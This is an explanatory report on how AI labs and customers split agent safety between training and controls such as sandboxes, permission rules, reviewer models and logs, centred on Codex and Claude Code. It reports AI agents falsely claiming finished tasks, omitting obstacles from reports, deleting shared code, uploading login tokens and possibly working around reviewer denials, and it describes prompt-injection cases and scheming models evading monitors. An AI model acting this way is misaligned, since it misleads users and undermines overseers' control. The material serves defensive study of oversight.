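# How AI labs and their customers divide agent safety between model training and deployment controls

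## The parts of an agent and the parties who control them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act for someone, such as by editing files, browsing websites, sending messages or moving money. A chatbot's mistake is a bad answer, but an agent can mistakenly delete a database or pay the wrong person. AI companies train some safeguards into the model, such as refusing harmful requests or ignoring instructions planted in a web page. Other safeguards are part of the software around the model, such as permission rules, isolated workspaces, automatic reviewers, human approvals and logs. People disagree about how much to rely on each kind, partly because different companies often supply the model and the software, and partly because customers have to configure much of the software themselves.

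### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. The harness is all the software around the model that turns this text into action and limits what the model can do. Florida Atlantic University's teaching page *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* states that the model never runs anything. It emits a request, such as to read a file, and the harness carries out the request and returns the result.

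*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given inputs. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no further tool calls, possibly after hundreds of calls.

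Most controls outside the model act after the model makes a tool call and before the call is executed. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report, frames the decision at that point as a question: "Under what conditions may a proposed model action become an external action?" The answer can differ between two products that use the same model, so Liu argues that testing the model alone is insufficient and that institutions should evaluate the model and its harness together.

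### The four parties

The model developer trains the model. The platform provider sells the product in which the model acts. The deployer uses the agent with its own systems, data or customers, and the user gives the agent tasks.

One company can hold several of these roles. Anthropic trains the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a coding agent, so it is both model developer and platform provider. When its own engineers run Claude Code on company servers, it is also the deployer. A freelance programmer who runs Claude Code on a laptop is both deployer and user. The roles can also be split between companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agent products and found that nearly all rely on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Many platform providers therefore sell an agent whose model another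 company trained. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill, so outsiders often cannot tell what either company did about safety.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that model developers work on resistance to attacks, that deployers isolate the agent, restrict its access and monitor it, and that users take care over the permissions they grant. The Forum is an industry body founded by leading model developers, so it has an interest in how much of this work falls to others.

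### One refund that becomes forty

In a hypothetical example, a retailer's customer complains that a $38 kettle arrived cracked, and a support worker types "Refund order 5512" to the company's agent. The agent looks up the order, finds that 39 other people bought kettles from the same batch, and proposes 40 refunds totaling $1,520. The retailer is the deployer, the support worker is the user, and outside suppliers provide the model and the platform.

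The first chance to prevent this is in training. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is of little use because a refund is an ordinary request. A disposition to stop and ask would help more. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes training scenarios that place Claude in ambiguous situations and reward it for pausing. In a filing to the US standards agency NIST, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest. Such a model might well ask about the other 39 orders, but it might also go ahead without asking. Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that this approach is limited, because whether an action is consequential often depends on circumstances the model cannot see. For example, the retailer may already have credited the other buyers.

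The system prompt is the standing text that the harness puts at the start of every conversation. The retailer could write "Refund only the order that the staff member names", and the model would usually comply, but the text cannot block a payment. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), argues that language models do not reliably separate commands from data, so an error or a planted instruction can defeat both the prompt and the training. AWS has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a control that sits outside the model, but the point about the prompt still holds.

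Tool permissions can block a payment. They apply the rule of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires. The strictest permission here limits the refund tool to the order on the open support ticket. The ticket system supplies the order number, so the model cannot substitute another, and 39 calls fail.

Looser rules, such as AWS's sample policies, would allow all forty refunds if the kettles were recent purchases. Those policies allow refunds under $500 and forbid any made more than 90 days after the order, and each $38 refund is reasonable on its own. The policies are written in Cedar, a language that evaluates one request at a time. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), the same request always gets the same answer, whatever came before it. This makes the rules easy to audit, but it also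 means they can't describe a sequence of actions.

Dogwood, which AWS released in 2026, adds rules based on the history of an agent's calls. One example in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* permits three money transfers in any five minutes and denies the fourth, and another caps the running total. A similar rule for refunds would allow three kettle refunds and deny any more until the five-minute window moved on. The count covers only one session, so AWS warns that it is not a hard limit on a caller who can start a new one.

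A cap on total spending can also fail when several requests arrive at once. In an AWS example repeated by InfoQ, three $2,000 transfers arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requested transfers denies the third. An agent can send forty refund calls at once, so the retailer's protection may depend on whether its policy counts completed or requested refunds. Rules of this kind also lose the automated mathematical checking that Cedar allows.

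A reviewer model is a separate model call that allows or blocks a proposed action in place of a person. It would compare "Refund order 5512" with a call to refund order 5513, which is an obvious mismatch. But its verdict is still a statistical judgment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in the company's own test, the reviewer in Claude Code let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. A reviewer that reads the request too loosely once will probably do so again, so forty refunds do not give it forty independent chances to catch the error. The retailer may have no reviewer at all. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that applications built on OpenAI's programming interface do not inherit the automatic reviewer in Codex, and that companies must add their own.

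A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. It can contain much of the damage a coding agent might do. It offers almost no protection here, because the agent must reach the payment system to do its job, although a sandbox could stop it from copying the customer list to an outside address. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands, so tools that a customer connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

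An approval prompt lets a person allow or reject an action before it runs. In OpenAI's example, a developer marks an order-cancellation tool as needing approval. When the model calls the tool, the harness records a pending request and pauses the run until someone accepts or rejects it. How carefully people review a request depends greatly on what the prompt shows. Most support workers would look twice at a single request for "40 refunds, $1,520", but they might approve forty separate $38 requests without much thought. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of prompts. That figure alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the proposed actions may have been fine, but Anthropic also describes people who stop paying close attention.

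Logs don't prevent the error, but they may be the only way anyone learns of it. The AWS platform records every policy decision, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. Comparing refunds with support tickets would reveal 39 payments that nobody had requested. To find out why the agent made them, the retailer would need the complete record of model replies, tool calls and results.

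The table shows who usually controls each of these layers, though this varies between products. The guardrails it lists are checks outside the model that screen inputs, outputs or the actions the agent is about to take.

| Layer | Who builds it | Who configures it | Fixed rule or statistical judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Model developer | Model developer; others only choose which model to use | Statistical |
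| System prompt | Platform provider and deployer | Deployer, within the provider's own instructions | Fixed text, which the model follows only statistically |
| Tool permissions | Platform provider (the enforcement) and tool makers (the tools) | Deployer; in consumer products, the user | Fixed rule |
| Guardrails | Model developer, platform provider or deployer | Deployer, where the product allows it | Mostly statistical; fixed for word lists and length limits |
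| Reviewer model | Platform provider, or a deployer with its own harness | Provider sets defaults; deployer adds trusted systems and exceptions | Statistical |
| Sandbox | Platform provider or deployer | Deployer or user | Fixed rule |
| Approval prompt | Platform provider | Deployer or user chooses which actions need it | Fixed trigger, human judgment |
| Logs | Platform provider | Deployer decides what to keep and who reads it | Fixed record, no decision |

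A fixed rule always stops what it was written to stop, but nothing else, so the $500 limit does not prevent forty small refunds. A statistical check can catch cases nobody foresaw but can also miss obvious ones. The Frontier Model Forum recommends using both, saying that fixed rules alone may reduce an agent's usefulness too much.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

In their account of Claude Code's reviewer, Anthropic's engineers give four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. Any of these could produce the forty refunds, and some layers work better than others against each.

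In the story as told, the cause is overeager behaviour. The model understood the goal, a fair outcome for people with broken kettles, but went beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic says this is tricky to catch because the action looks like sensible problem-solving. Training the model to ask first targets this behaviour directly, as does a reviewer that compares the action with the request. Permissions help only if someone has limited them to what the task requires.

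Suppose instead that 5512 is also a batch number in the stock system, and the agent confuses the forty orders in that batch with the one it should refund. This is an honest mistake about how far an action reaches. Training the agent to pause when uncertain helps less here, because nothing seems uncertain. A limit on the number of refunds would contain the error, and an approval prompt showing the number of refunds and their total would expose it. Anthropic told NIST that existing security standards have no category for honest mistakes or overeager behaviour, because they assume an attacker or a person misusing the system, whereas here a working agent causes harm with permissions it legitimately holds.

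In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, to divert it from the user's task. For example, the customer's complaint could include a line ordering refunds for 39 accomplices. Developers train models to disregard such text, and guardrails can screen for it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* illustrates its guardrails with a message that demands a $1,000 refund. In OpenAI's software kit, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, so OpenAI advises builders who need to check every tool call to put the check next to the tool that takes the action. If detection fails, tool permissions and the sandbox limit what the attacker can do.

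A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. For example, a model that had learned to value closing complaints above everything else might refund all forty buyers to prevent 39 more tickets. When Anthropic introduced the reviewer, it wrote that it did not see this cause in practice, though it tests every model for it. In this case the training itself has failed, and a system prompt may not help because it relies on the same model to follow it. Permissions, sandboxes and outside reviewers can still block the action, whatever its cause, if they cover it. Logs matter more than usual because a series of permitted actions may show a pattern that no single action does.

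Anthropic says that the harness and the environment, rather than the model, determine what an agent can do once something has gone wrong. The kettle example supports this, because a refund tool tied to the open ticket stops the 39 extra payments whichever of the four causes is responsible. But only the retailer knows its own refund rules, only the platform provider can offer a place to enforce them, and only the model developer can make the agent less likely to attempt refunds that break them. The questions for each layer of an agent are therefore who supplies it, who configures it, who tests it, and who is accountable when it fails.

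## OpenAI's Codex: trained behaviour, sandbox and automatic review

OpenAI fills three of the four roles for Codex. It trains the models, sells the product built around them, and deploys that product on its own engineers' computers. It has also published system cards for the models, documentation for the controls and an account of the settings it uses internally. Together these describe in unusual detail how one company splits safety between training and the harness. Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that the product is safe enough to buy.

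### How the system cards divide the safeguards

In May 2025 Codex was a cloud service. Each task ran in its own container, an isolated temporary computer that OpenAI hosted, with no internet access while the model, codex-1, was working. OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) named four risks specific to the product and listed safeguards against each. The table sorts those safeguards by whether they are inside or outside the model.

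| Risk | Trained into the model | Supplied by the product |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for something harmful, such as malware | Refusing harmful tasks | No network access; monitoring of requests |
| Codex makes a mistake | None listed | No network access; no files from outside the container; a record of changes for the user to review |
| Codex falsely claims to have finished a task | Admitting failure | A record of changes for the user to review |
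| Prompt injection | Ignoring planted instructions | No network access; no files from outside the container; a record of changes for the user to review |

OpenAI listed no safety training against ordinary mistakes. It relied on the container, because an agent without a network connection cannot wipe a remote database. A sandbox cannot prevent false claims of success, so OpenAI used training to reduce them. In early testing, codex-1 often claimed to have finished impossible tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. OpenAI built training environments with missing files and other obstacles, penalised the model when its results did not match its actions, and rewarded it for reporting what was missing. On synthetic tests, the share of cases in which the model correctly reported that it couldn't complete the task rose from 15% to 85%. Users had to catch the remaining failures by reading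 the log and the list of changes.

OpenAI used both training and deployment controls against prompt injection. In OpenAI's own test, codex-1 ignored 98% of planted instructions, but the examples OpenAI gives are fairly crude, such as telling the model to output "HACKED!" as its final answer. The lack of network access probably gave more protection. It kept the model away from hostile web pages, and if an instruction hidden in the user's own code succeeded, the agent could not send stolen data anywhere.

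According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), users then told the company that they understood the risks of giving the agent more internet access and wanted to decide for themselves how much it had. An agent may need internet access to install software that the user forgot to include, for example. OpenAI let users give the agent access to chosen sites or the whole internet for each project, which passed a safety decision from OpenAI to the user.

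Codex also began running on customers' own machines. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card*, from September 2025, covers a model that ran in a local terminal or code editor as well as in the cloud. Four months earlier, OpenAI had cited accidental destruction of local files as an example of harm the container prevented.

By February 2026 OpenAI was training its models to avoid destroying users' data. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) had distinguished "model-level" from "product-level" mitigations in December, and the GPT-5.3-Codex card gave each kind its own chapter. The product chapter covers the sandbox and network access, and the model chapter covers only data destruction. A simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to delete work permanently, and OpenAI had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered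 edits the user had made during a task. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. The model chapter also describes a change to the harness. OpenAI added text to the command-line version of Codex to make the model clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

The two newest cards no longer follow this plan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared in September and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. Both describe general-purpose models rather than ones built for Codex, and their chapters are organised by type of risk and behaviour, such as alignment and how easily other systems can monitor the model. The GPT-6.2 card covers both safety training and security controls in one chapter on safeguards.

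The September card also contains a test called "Respecting Auto-Review", after the reviewer model in Codex. With this test, OpenAI now checks whether the model respects a control outside it. This matters because a reviewer's refusal achieves little if the agent then finds another way to do the same thing. In a revision six days after publication, OpenAI cautioned that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

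### The controls around the model

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two settings that determine most of what Codex can do on a user's computer. The sandbox mode sets what is technically possible, and the approval policy sets when the agent must stop and ask.

Codex has three sandbox modes. In read-only mode, it can read files and answer questions but needs approval to do anything else. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run commands in the current project folder, though some subfolders stay read-only, including those that hold the project's version history and Codex's own settings. Full access removes the sandbox, and OpenAI puts the word "danger" in the setting's name. The operating system enforces the first two modes, so their limits apply however the model behaves. When Codex starts, it recommends workspace-write for folders under version control, where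 a user can usually recover earlier versions of a file, and read-only for other folders.

The usual approval policy, "on-request", lets Codex work freely inside the sandbox but makes it ask before it edits a file elsewhere or uses the network. A stricter policy, "untrusted", makes it ask before running any command not known to be read-only. A third, "never", turns off the prompts, so its effect depends entirely on the sandbox. Combined with read-only mode, it prevents the agent from changing anything or asking to do so. Combined with full access, it leaves the model's training as the only thing in Codex that could stop a harmful command.

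Codex can also use tools from other companies, and the protection then depends partly on the tool's maker. If the maker has labelled a tool as destructive, Codex always asks for approval before making a destructive call to it. Without that label, the customer cannot count on being asked.

Commands have no network access by default. One setting turns access on, and a separate filter, which a customer could easily overlook, limits it to particular sites. With access on and the filter off, commands can reach the whole internet. With both on, they can reach only the outside sites the customer has allowed, and a rule that blocks a site overrides one that allows it. Web search is a separate tool. By default, it returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live ones. This reduces exposure to planted instructions, but OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

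The cloud version runs each task in two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install software and may hold passwords or keys the customer has supplied. Codex removes those secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent runs offline unless the customer has enabled internet access.

Command rules make exceptions to the sandbox. A rule matches the opening words of a command and allows the command, blocks it or requires approval. For example, one of OpenAI's own rules lets Codex view proposed code changes on GitHub, a code-hosting site, without asking. A rule is dangerous if it matches too many commands. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python command can run almost any program,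 such a rule removes most of the protection. They also found a configuration file that always allowed a command for starting Codex with no sandbox or approvals. Since employees of the company that makes Codex wrote such rules, other customers probably have too.

Administrators can prevent some of these choices by setting managed requirements, which users cannot override. These requirements can limit which sandbox modes and kinds of web search are available, and who may review approval requests. Without them, an employee who tires of approval prompts can switch to full access.

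### How OpenAI configures Codex for its own staff

In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) published parts of the configuration it was using in May. The table compares them with the defaults.

| Setting | Codex default | OpenAI's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | Workspace-write recommended for version-controlled folders, read-only for others | Either one; staff cannot select full access |
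| Writable folders | Current project and temporary folders | Also a general development folder |
| Who answers approval requests | The user | Auto-review |
| Network access for commands | Off | Allowed for expected sites, blocked for some, approval needed for unfamiliar ones |
| Local network addresses | Blocked | Allowed |
| Web search | OpenAI's stored index | The same, and staff cannot change it |
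| Export of activity logs | Off | On |
| Text of users' requests in exported logs | Removed | Included |

Some of OpenAI's choices are looser than the defaults. Its sample configuration makes a whole development folder writable, so Codex asks for permission less often, but an agent working on one project could delete files from another without any prompt or review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* recommends making narrow additions to the sandbox to fit routine work, but a folder that holds many projects is fairly broad.

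The samples also show which protections OpenAI considers essential. The limit on sandbox modes is in the requirements file, which staff cannot override. The line that turns on Auto-review is in an ordinary settings file, so OpenAI apparently lets its engineers answer prompts themselves instead of using the reviewer. Staff must also log in through the company's ChatGPT workspace, so their Codex activity is available in its compliance logs.

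OpenAI uses the Codex logs to explain security alerts. Ordinary security software can show that a program started or a file changed, but not why. When the software flags something unusual, another AI agent reads the logs, including the original request, tool calls, approval decisions and blocked connections. The security team then uses the agent's analysis to judge whether Codex behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or did something that needs investigation. OpenAI does not report how many alerts fell into each group, so its account is useful as an example configuration but provides little evidence of how well that configuration works.

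By default, a company that installs Codex gets an offline sandbox and approval prompts, but no exported logs and no rule that stops employees from weakening the settings. To come close to OpenAI's arrangement, it must choose which sandbox modes to permit, which folders and sites the agent may use, which commands can skip approval, and whether a person or Auto-review answers the remaining approval requests. It must also decide who reads the logs and whether to keep the text of users' requests, which may contain source code or sensitive data. OpenAI cannot make most of these choices for a customer because it does not know which of the customer's systems matter.

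### Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. To explain the release, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI argue that frequent approval prompts can make an agent less safe, because some users respond by switching to full access, writing overly broad command rules, or approving commands they don't understand. The prompts also make long tasks impractical, since the agent may stop every few minutes to wait for approval.

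With Auto-review on, the main agent works in the same sandbox under the same limits. When it requests an action outside those limits, Codex sends the request to a second agent, which in April ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. This reviewer receives the exact action proposed and a shortened transcript with the user's messages, relevant tool calls and their results, but not the main agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing context without changing anything, but rarely does.

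The reviewer then weighs the risk of the action against what the user has authorised. Its policy covers sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, weakening security and causing damage that is hard to undo. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead where the policy allows them. High-risk actions need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer denies critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run. Companies can replace part of the policy with their own, for example to reflect how much risk they are willing to accept.

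After a denial, Codex gives the main agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to seek the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer method or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied, but the reviewer examines it again and may still deny it.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the results with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, with no review. The other 720 needed permission to leave it, and Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times instead of 3, which is 240 times as often. OpenAI puts the overall reduction in interruptions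 at roughly 200-fold. The ratios vary with the type of work and the sandbox settings.

These figures measure how convenient Auto-review is, not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. The reviewer's recall, the share of dangerous actions it denies, allows a rough estimate. Recall was 90.3% in OpenAI's synthetic tests of overeager actions. If all seven denials were correct and the reviewer does equally well on real requests, the 720 requests included about 7.75 dangerous ones (7 divided by 0.903), made up of the seven it denied and about 0.75 that it approved. At that rate, a company whose agents took a million actions would let through about 75 dangerous ones. The true number could be much higher or lower, because real requests differ from synthetic ones and some of the seven denials may have been false alarms.

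OpenAI reports a much higher recall of 99.3% for prompt injection, but this covers only three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside address. Recall falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and tampering with data, according to a footnote. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because they were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with it. That may be right, but OpenAI built the tests, ran them and judged the disputed cases. It also does not state how many cases there were.

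On a third test, MonitoringBench, the reviewer scored 96.1% on the hard version. A run counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, so the score does not measure the share of individual harmful actions the reviewer would stop. OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate for overeager actions is also not directly comparable to the 17% that Anthropic reported for Claude Code's reviewer, because Anthropic used real actions.

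The most useful comparison would be with human reviewers. In a sample of OpenAI's own Codex requests from March 2026 that users had approved, Auto-review approved 99.1% of escalated requests. This shows that Auto-review seldom blocks what people would allow, but it does not test whether Auto-review stops what careful people would reject. If users approved some requests carelessly, agreeing with them would be a fault. Trębacz and colleagues do not report what share of the same dangerous requests people would catch, so their results do not establish whether Auto-review is safer than manual approval. The case for Auto-review over full access is clearer, because full access has no check at the boundary.

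OpenAI acknowledges several limits. Its human and automated testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. The company is fixing these, but does not expect a reviewer of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees. Auto-review also reviews only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, so in the illustration it did not review 9,280 actions, nearly 93% of the total. An agent working entirely inside the sandbox can still delete project files or write insecure code, which can do harm later if a person accepts and deploys it.

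For the same reason, OpenAI says Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intentions. A scheming model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues recommend additional methods, including chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another system reads the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

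That backup may be getting weaker. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who reviews system cards, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. He sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to fix this and expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters. He accepts that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts. In April, Trębacz and colleagues had looked forward to agents that companies could trust with the same permissions as employees, perhaps as soon as late 2026. The November findings are a reason to keep agents' permissions narrower.

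### A flaw in GPT-6.2 and a fix in Codex

The new models also had a problem similar to the false claims of 2025. In the card's summary, as Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, a model might fail to find a file it needed, finish the task another way and not mention the missing file, so the user would trust the result more than they should.

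In 2025 OpenAI responded to false claims with new training. This time it also changed the harness, by adding instructions in Codex. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that these instructions substantially reduce the omissions. A company can change instructions much faster than it can retrain a model. They also suit this problem better than most of Codex's other controls, because the sandbox and Auto-review act on what the agent does, while the problem is what it leaves out of its final message. A user could discover the omission from the command log, but only by reading it closely.

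The fix has two weaknesses. Like a system prompt, the instructions can make omissions rarer but cannot rule them out. They also apply only in Codex, so a company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 through OpenAI's API gets the model's tendency without the correction, and would have to notice the problem and write its own instructions. Testing the model alone would therefore underrate Codex, and testing Codex would overrate an agent that lacks the instructions, which supports Liu's case for evaluating each model together with its harness.

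## Anthropic's Claude Code: from approval prompts to a reviewer model

Claude Code began with the user as its main safeguard. It used to ask before every file change and command, and its sandbox was an option that users had to set up. Codex, by contrast, works inside a sandbox and needs permission only to leave it. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a reviewer model answers most of Claude Code's permission requests, and by the end of September it was the usual starting mode for customers on every plan. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic has also published a test of how well people review these requests. Nearly all of the evidence comes from Anthropic or firms it worked with.

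### How auto mode became the default

Before March, users had two ways to avoid the prompts. They could set up the sandbox, which Anthropic describes as safe but laborious because each new capability needs configuring. Or they could start Claude Code with the flag "dangerously-skip-permissions", which removed the prompts without replacing them. Anthropic had reason to worry about unchecked agents. Its internal incident log included a case in which Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code, and others in which it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change a production database.

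Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced the mode as a research preview for Team plan customers. It warned that the reviewer might still allow risky actions and advised people to keep using isolated environments. The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed* repeated that advice. In June, Anthropic (2026) extended auto mode to customers who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, but they had to turn it on with a setting.

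The larger change came in August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Enterprise and cloud customers had about six more weeks before the switch. Anthropic's change log shows the default reaching cloud providers on September 25 and "every plan and provider" on September 28. So an enterprise that has never chosen a permission mode now gets auto mode if its software is up to date.

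According to Anthropic's current documentation, some sessions still start in Manual mode, which asks the user before most actions. These include sessions at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and unattended runs that a script starts. Since nobody is there to answer during an unattended run, Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the customer has arranged for something else to approve it. Administrators can choose a different starting mode for everyone or remove auto mode. In October Anthropic announced that it was extending the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their organisations followed.

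Anthropic has weakened its advice about isolation. *Choose a permission mode*, its documentation from after the August change, does not list isolation as a requirement for hands-off work in auto mode and describes a sandbox or container as extra protection. It still requires isolation for sessions that skip permissions entirely. A mistaken approval by the reviewer in Codex lets one action out of a sandbox, but Claude Code may have no sandbox, so its reviewer is often the last check before a command runs.

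Anthropic also gains commercially when agents stop less often. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopt auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though these adopters may have been heavier users to begin with.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode checks both what Claude reads and what it does. When a tool returns a web page, a file or the output of a command, a scanner on Anthropic's servers examines the content before Claude receives it. If it looks like a prompt injection, the scanner adds a warning telling Claude to distrust the content and return to the user's request. The scanner leaves the text in place, so this layer works only if Claude follows the warning.

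Anthropic sorts proposed actions into three tiers:

1. Claude Code immediately allows tools that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, along with actions that the user's own rules permit.
2. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse them through version control.
3. It sends everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, tools from other companies, changes to files elsewhere and the launch of subagents, which are helper agents that take on part of a task.

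Some user rules would defeat the third tier, such as the blanket Python rules that Trębacz and colleagues found among OpenAI's staff. While auto mode is on, it suspends the rules of this kind that Anthropic has listed, but Anthropic concedes that the list will always be incomplete.

The tiers have also become stricter. In the current version, edits to sensitive files inside the project, such as Claude Code's own settings, go to the reviewer. Claude Code normally asks the user to approve a command that would delete their whole home folder, and denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. According to Anthropic's change log, even read-only shell commands now wait for the reviewer's verdict when the reviewer runs on Anthropic's servers.

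The reviewer works in two stages. It first outputs a single yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run immediately. If an action is flagged, the reviewer examines the same material again, reasoning step by step, and the second verdict determines whether the action runs. This saves money and time because the reviewer reasons only about flagged actions.

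In the March design, the reviewer sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but not Claude's messages or the tool results. Anthropic removed Claude's messages because an agent can write a persuasive case for a bad action, such as by claiming that the user implicitly approved it earlier. It removed tool results because planted instructions arrive in them. For example, if a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", the reviewer never reads the file, so the file cannot mislead it. The reviewer can still block the action because it sees a tool call that would send passwords to an address the user never mentioned.

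With this design, however, if Claude proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named it, the reviewer cannot determine whether Claude found the job in a list or made it up. Anthropic tested the alternatives on its set of overeager actions. A reviewer that also received Claude's messages and the tool results did worse, perhaps because Claude's framing influenced its decisions. A reviewer that received only tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had clearly requested. OpenAI's Auto-review does receive relevant tool results. Anthropic has since given its reviewer a few more facts, including the project's standing instructions and, before a command that might discard work, whether there are unsaved changes.

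Another benefit of ignoring Claude's reasoning is that a block rule can still stop a model's action when its reasoning conceals a bad intention. Catching a harmful action that looks ordinary would require a monitor that reads the reasoning.

When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer method and not to work around the restriction. The user can find the action in a list of recent blocks and approve a retry. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. If the reviewer returns no verdict, for instance because the server fails, the action does not run.

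Unattended runs are more worrying. As of March, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached the limit on blocked actions, which Anthropic described as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code instead blocks the action and lets Claude continue. This keeps false alarms from ending long jobs, but it also gives a persistent agent more attempts.

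Subagents need extra checks because each one receives its task from Claude as if from the user, which makes the whole task look authorised. The reviewer checks the task before Claude delegates it, then each action the subagent takes, and finally the subagent's report. If the report looks compromised, Claude still receives it, with a warning attached.

Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. This partly counteracts the training that rewards Claude for pausing when a request is ambiguous, and leaves more of the ambiguous cases to the reviewer.

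### What Anthropic fixes and what the customer sets

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains how customers adapt the reviewer to their own systems. The table combines it with the March design.

| Part of auto mode | What Anthropic supplies | What the customer can set |
|---|---|---|
| How the reviewer interprets actions and consent | A fixed text, the same for everyone | Nothing |
| Places the reviewer trusts | The current project and its linked repositories | The company's own code hosts, storage and internal sites |
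| Actions to block | More than twenty default rules | Additional or replacement rules |
| Exceptions to the blocks | A short default list | Additional or replacement exceptions |
| Permission rules enforced before the reviewer | The mechanism | Which actions always need a person, and which never run |
| Limit on repeated blocks | Three in a row or 20 in total | Nothing |
| Starting mode | Auto mode, with the exceptions above | Another mode, or no auto mode at all |

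Customers write the reviewer's rules as ordinary sentences, such as "Never send repository contents to third-party code-review APIs". Users can override a soft rule by asking for the exact action, but they cannot override a hard rule. For example, under a soft rule, "force-push this branch" authorises force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of some code, but "Clean up the repo" is too general to authorise it.

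The reviewer may misapply even a hard rule, because it is a model interpreting text. Anthropic tells customers to use a permission rule for anything that must never happen, since Claude Code enforces those rules before it consults the reviewer. The reviewer also enforces restrictions that the user types into the conversation, such as "don't push until I review", but these can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space.

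A company can easily make two mistakes when configuring the reviewer's rules. The first is relying on the organisation's soft rules, which give an administrator less control than the settings page implies because an employee can override them with a personal exception. The second is writing a new list of rules without the marker that stands for the defaults, which discards every built-in rule of that type. If the list is for hard rules, this removes the built-in ban on leaking data. The reviewer ignores rules stored in the project folder, because otherwise anyone who contributed to the code could add an exception for themselves.

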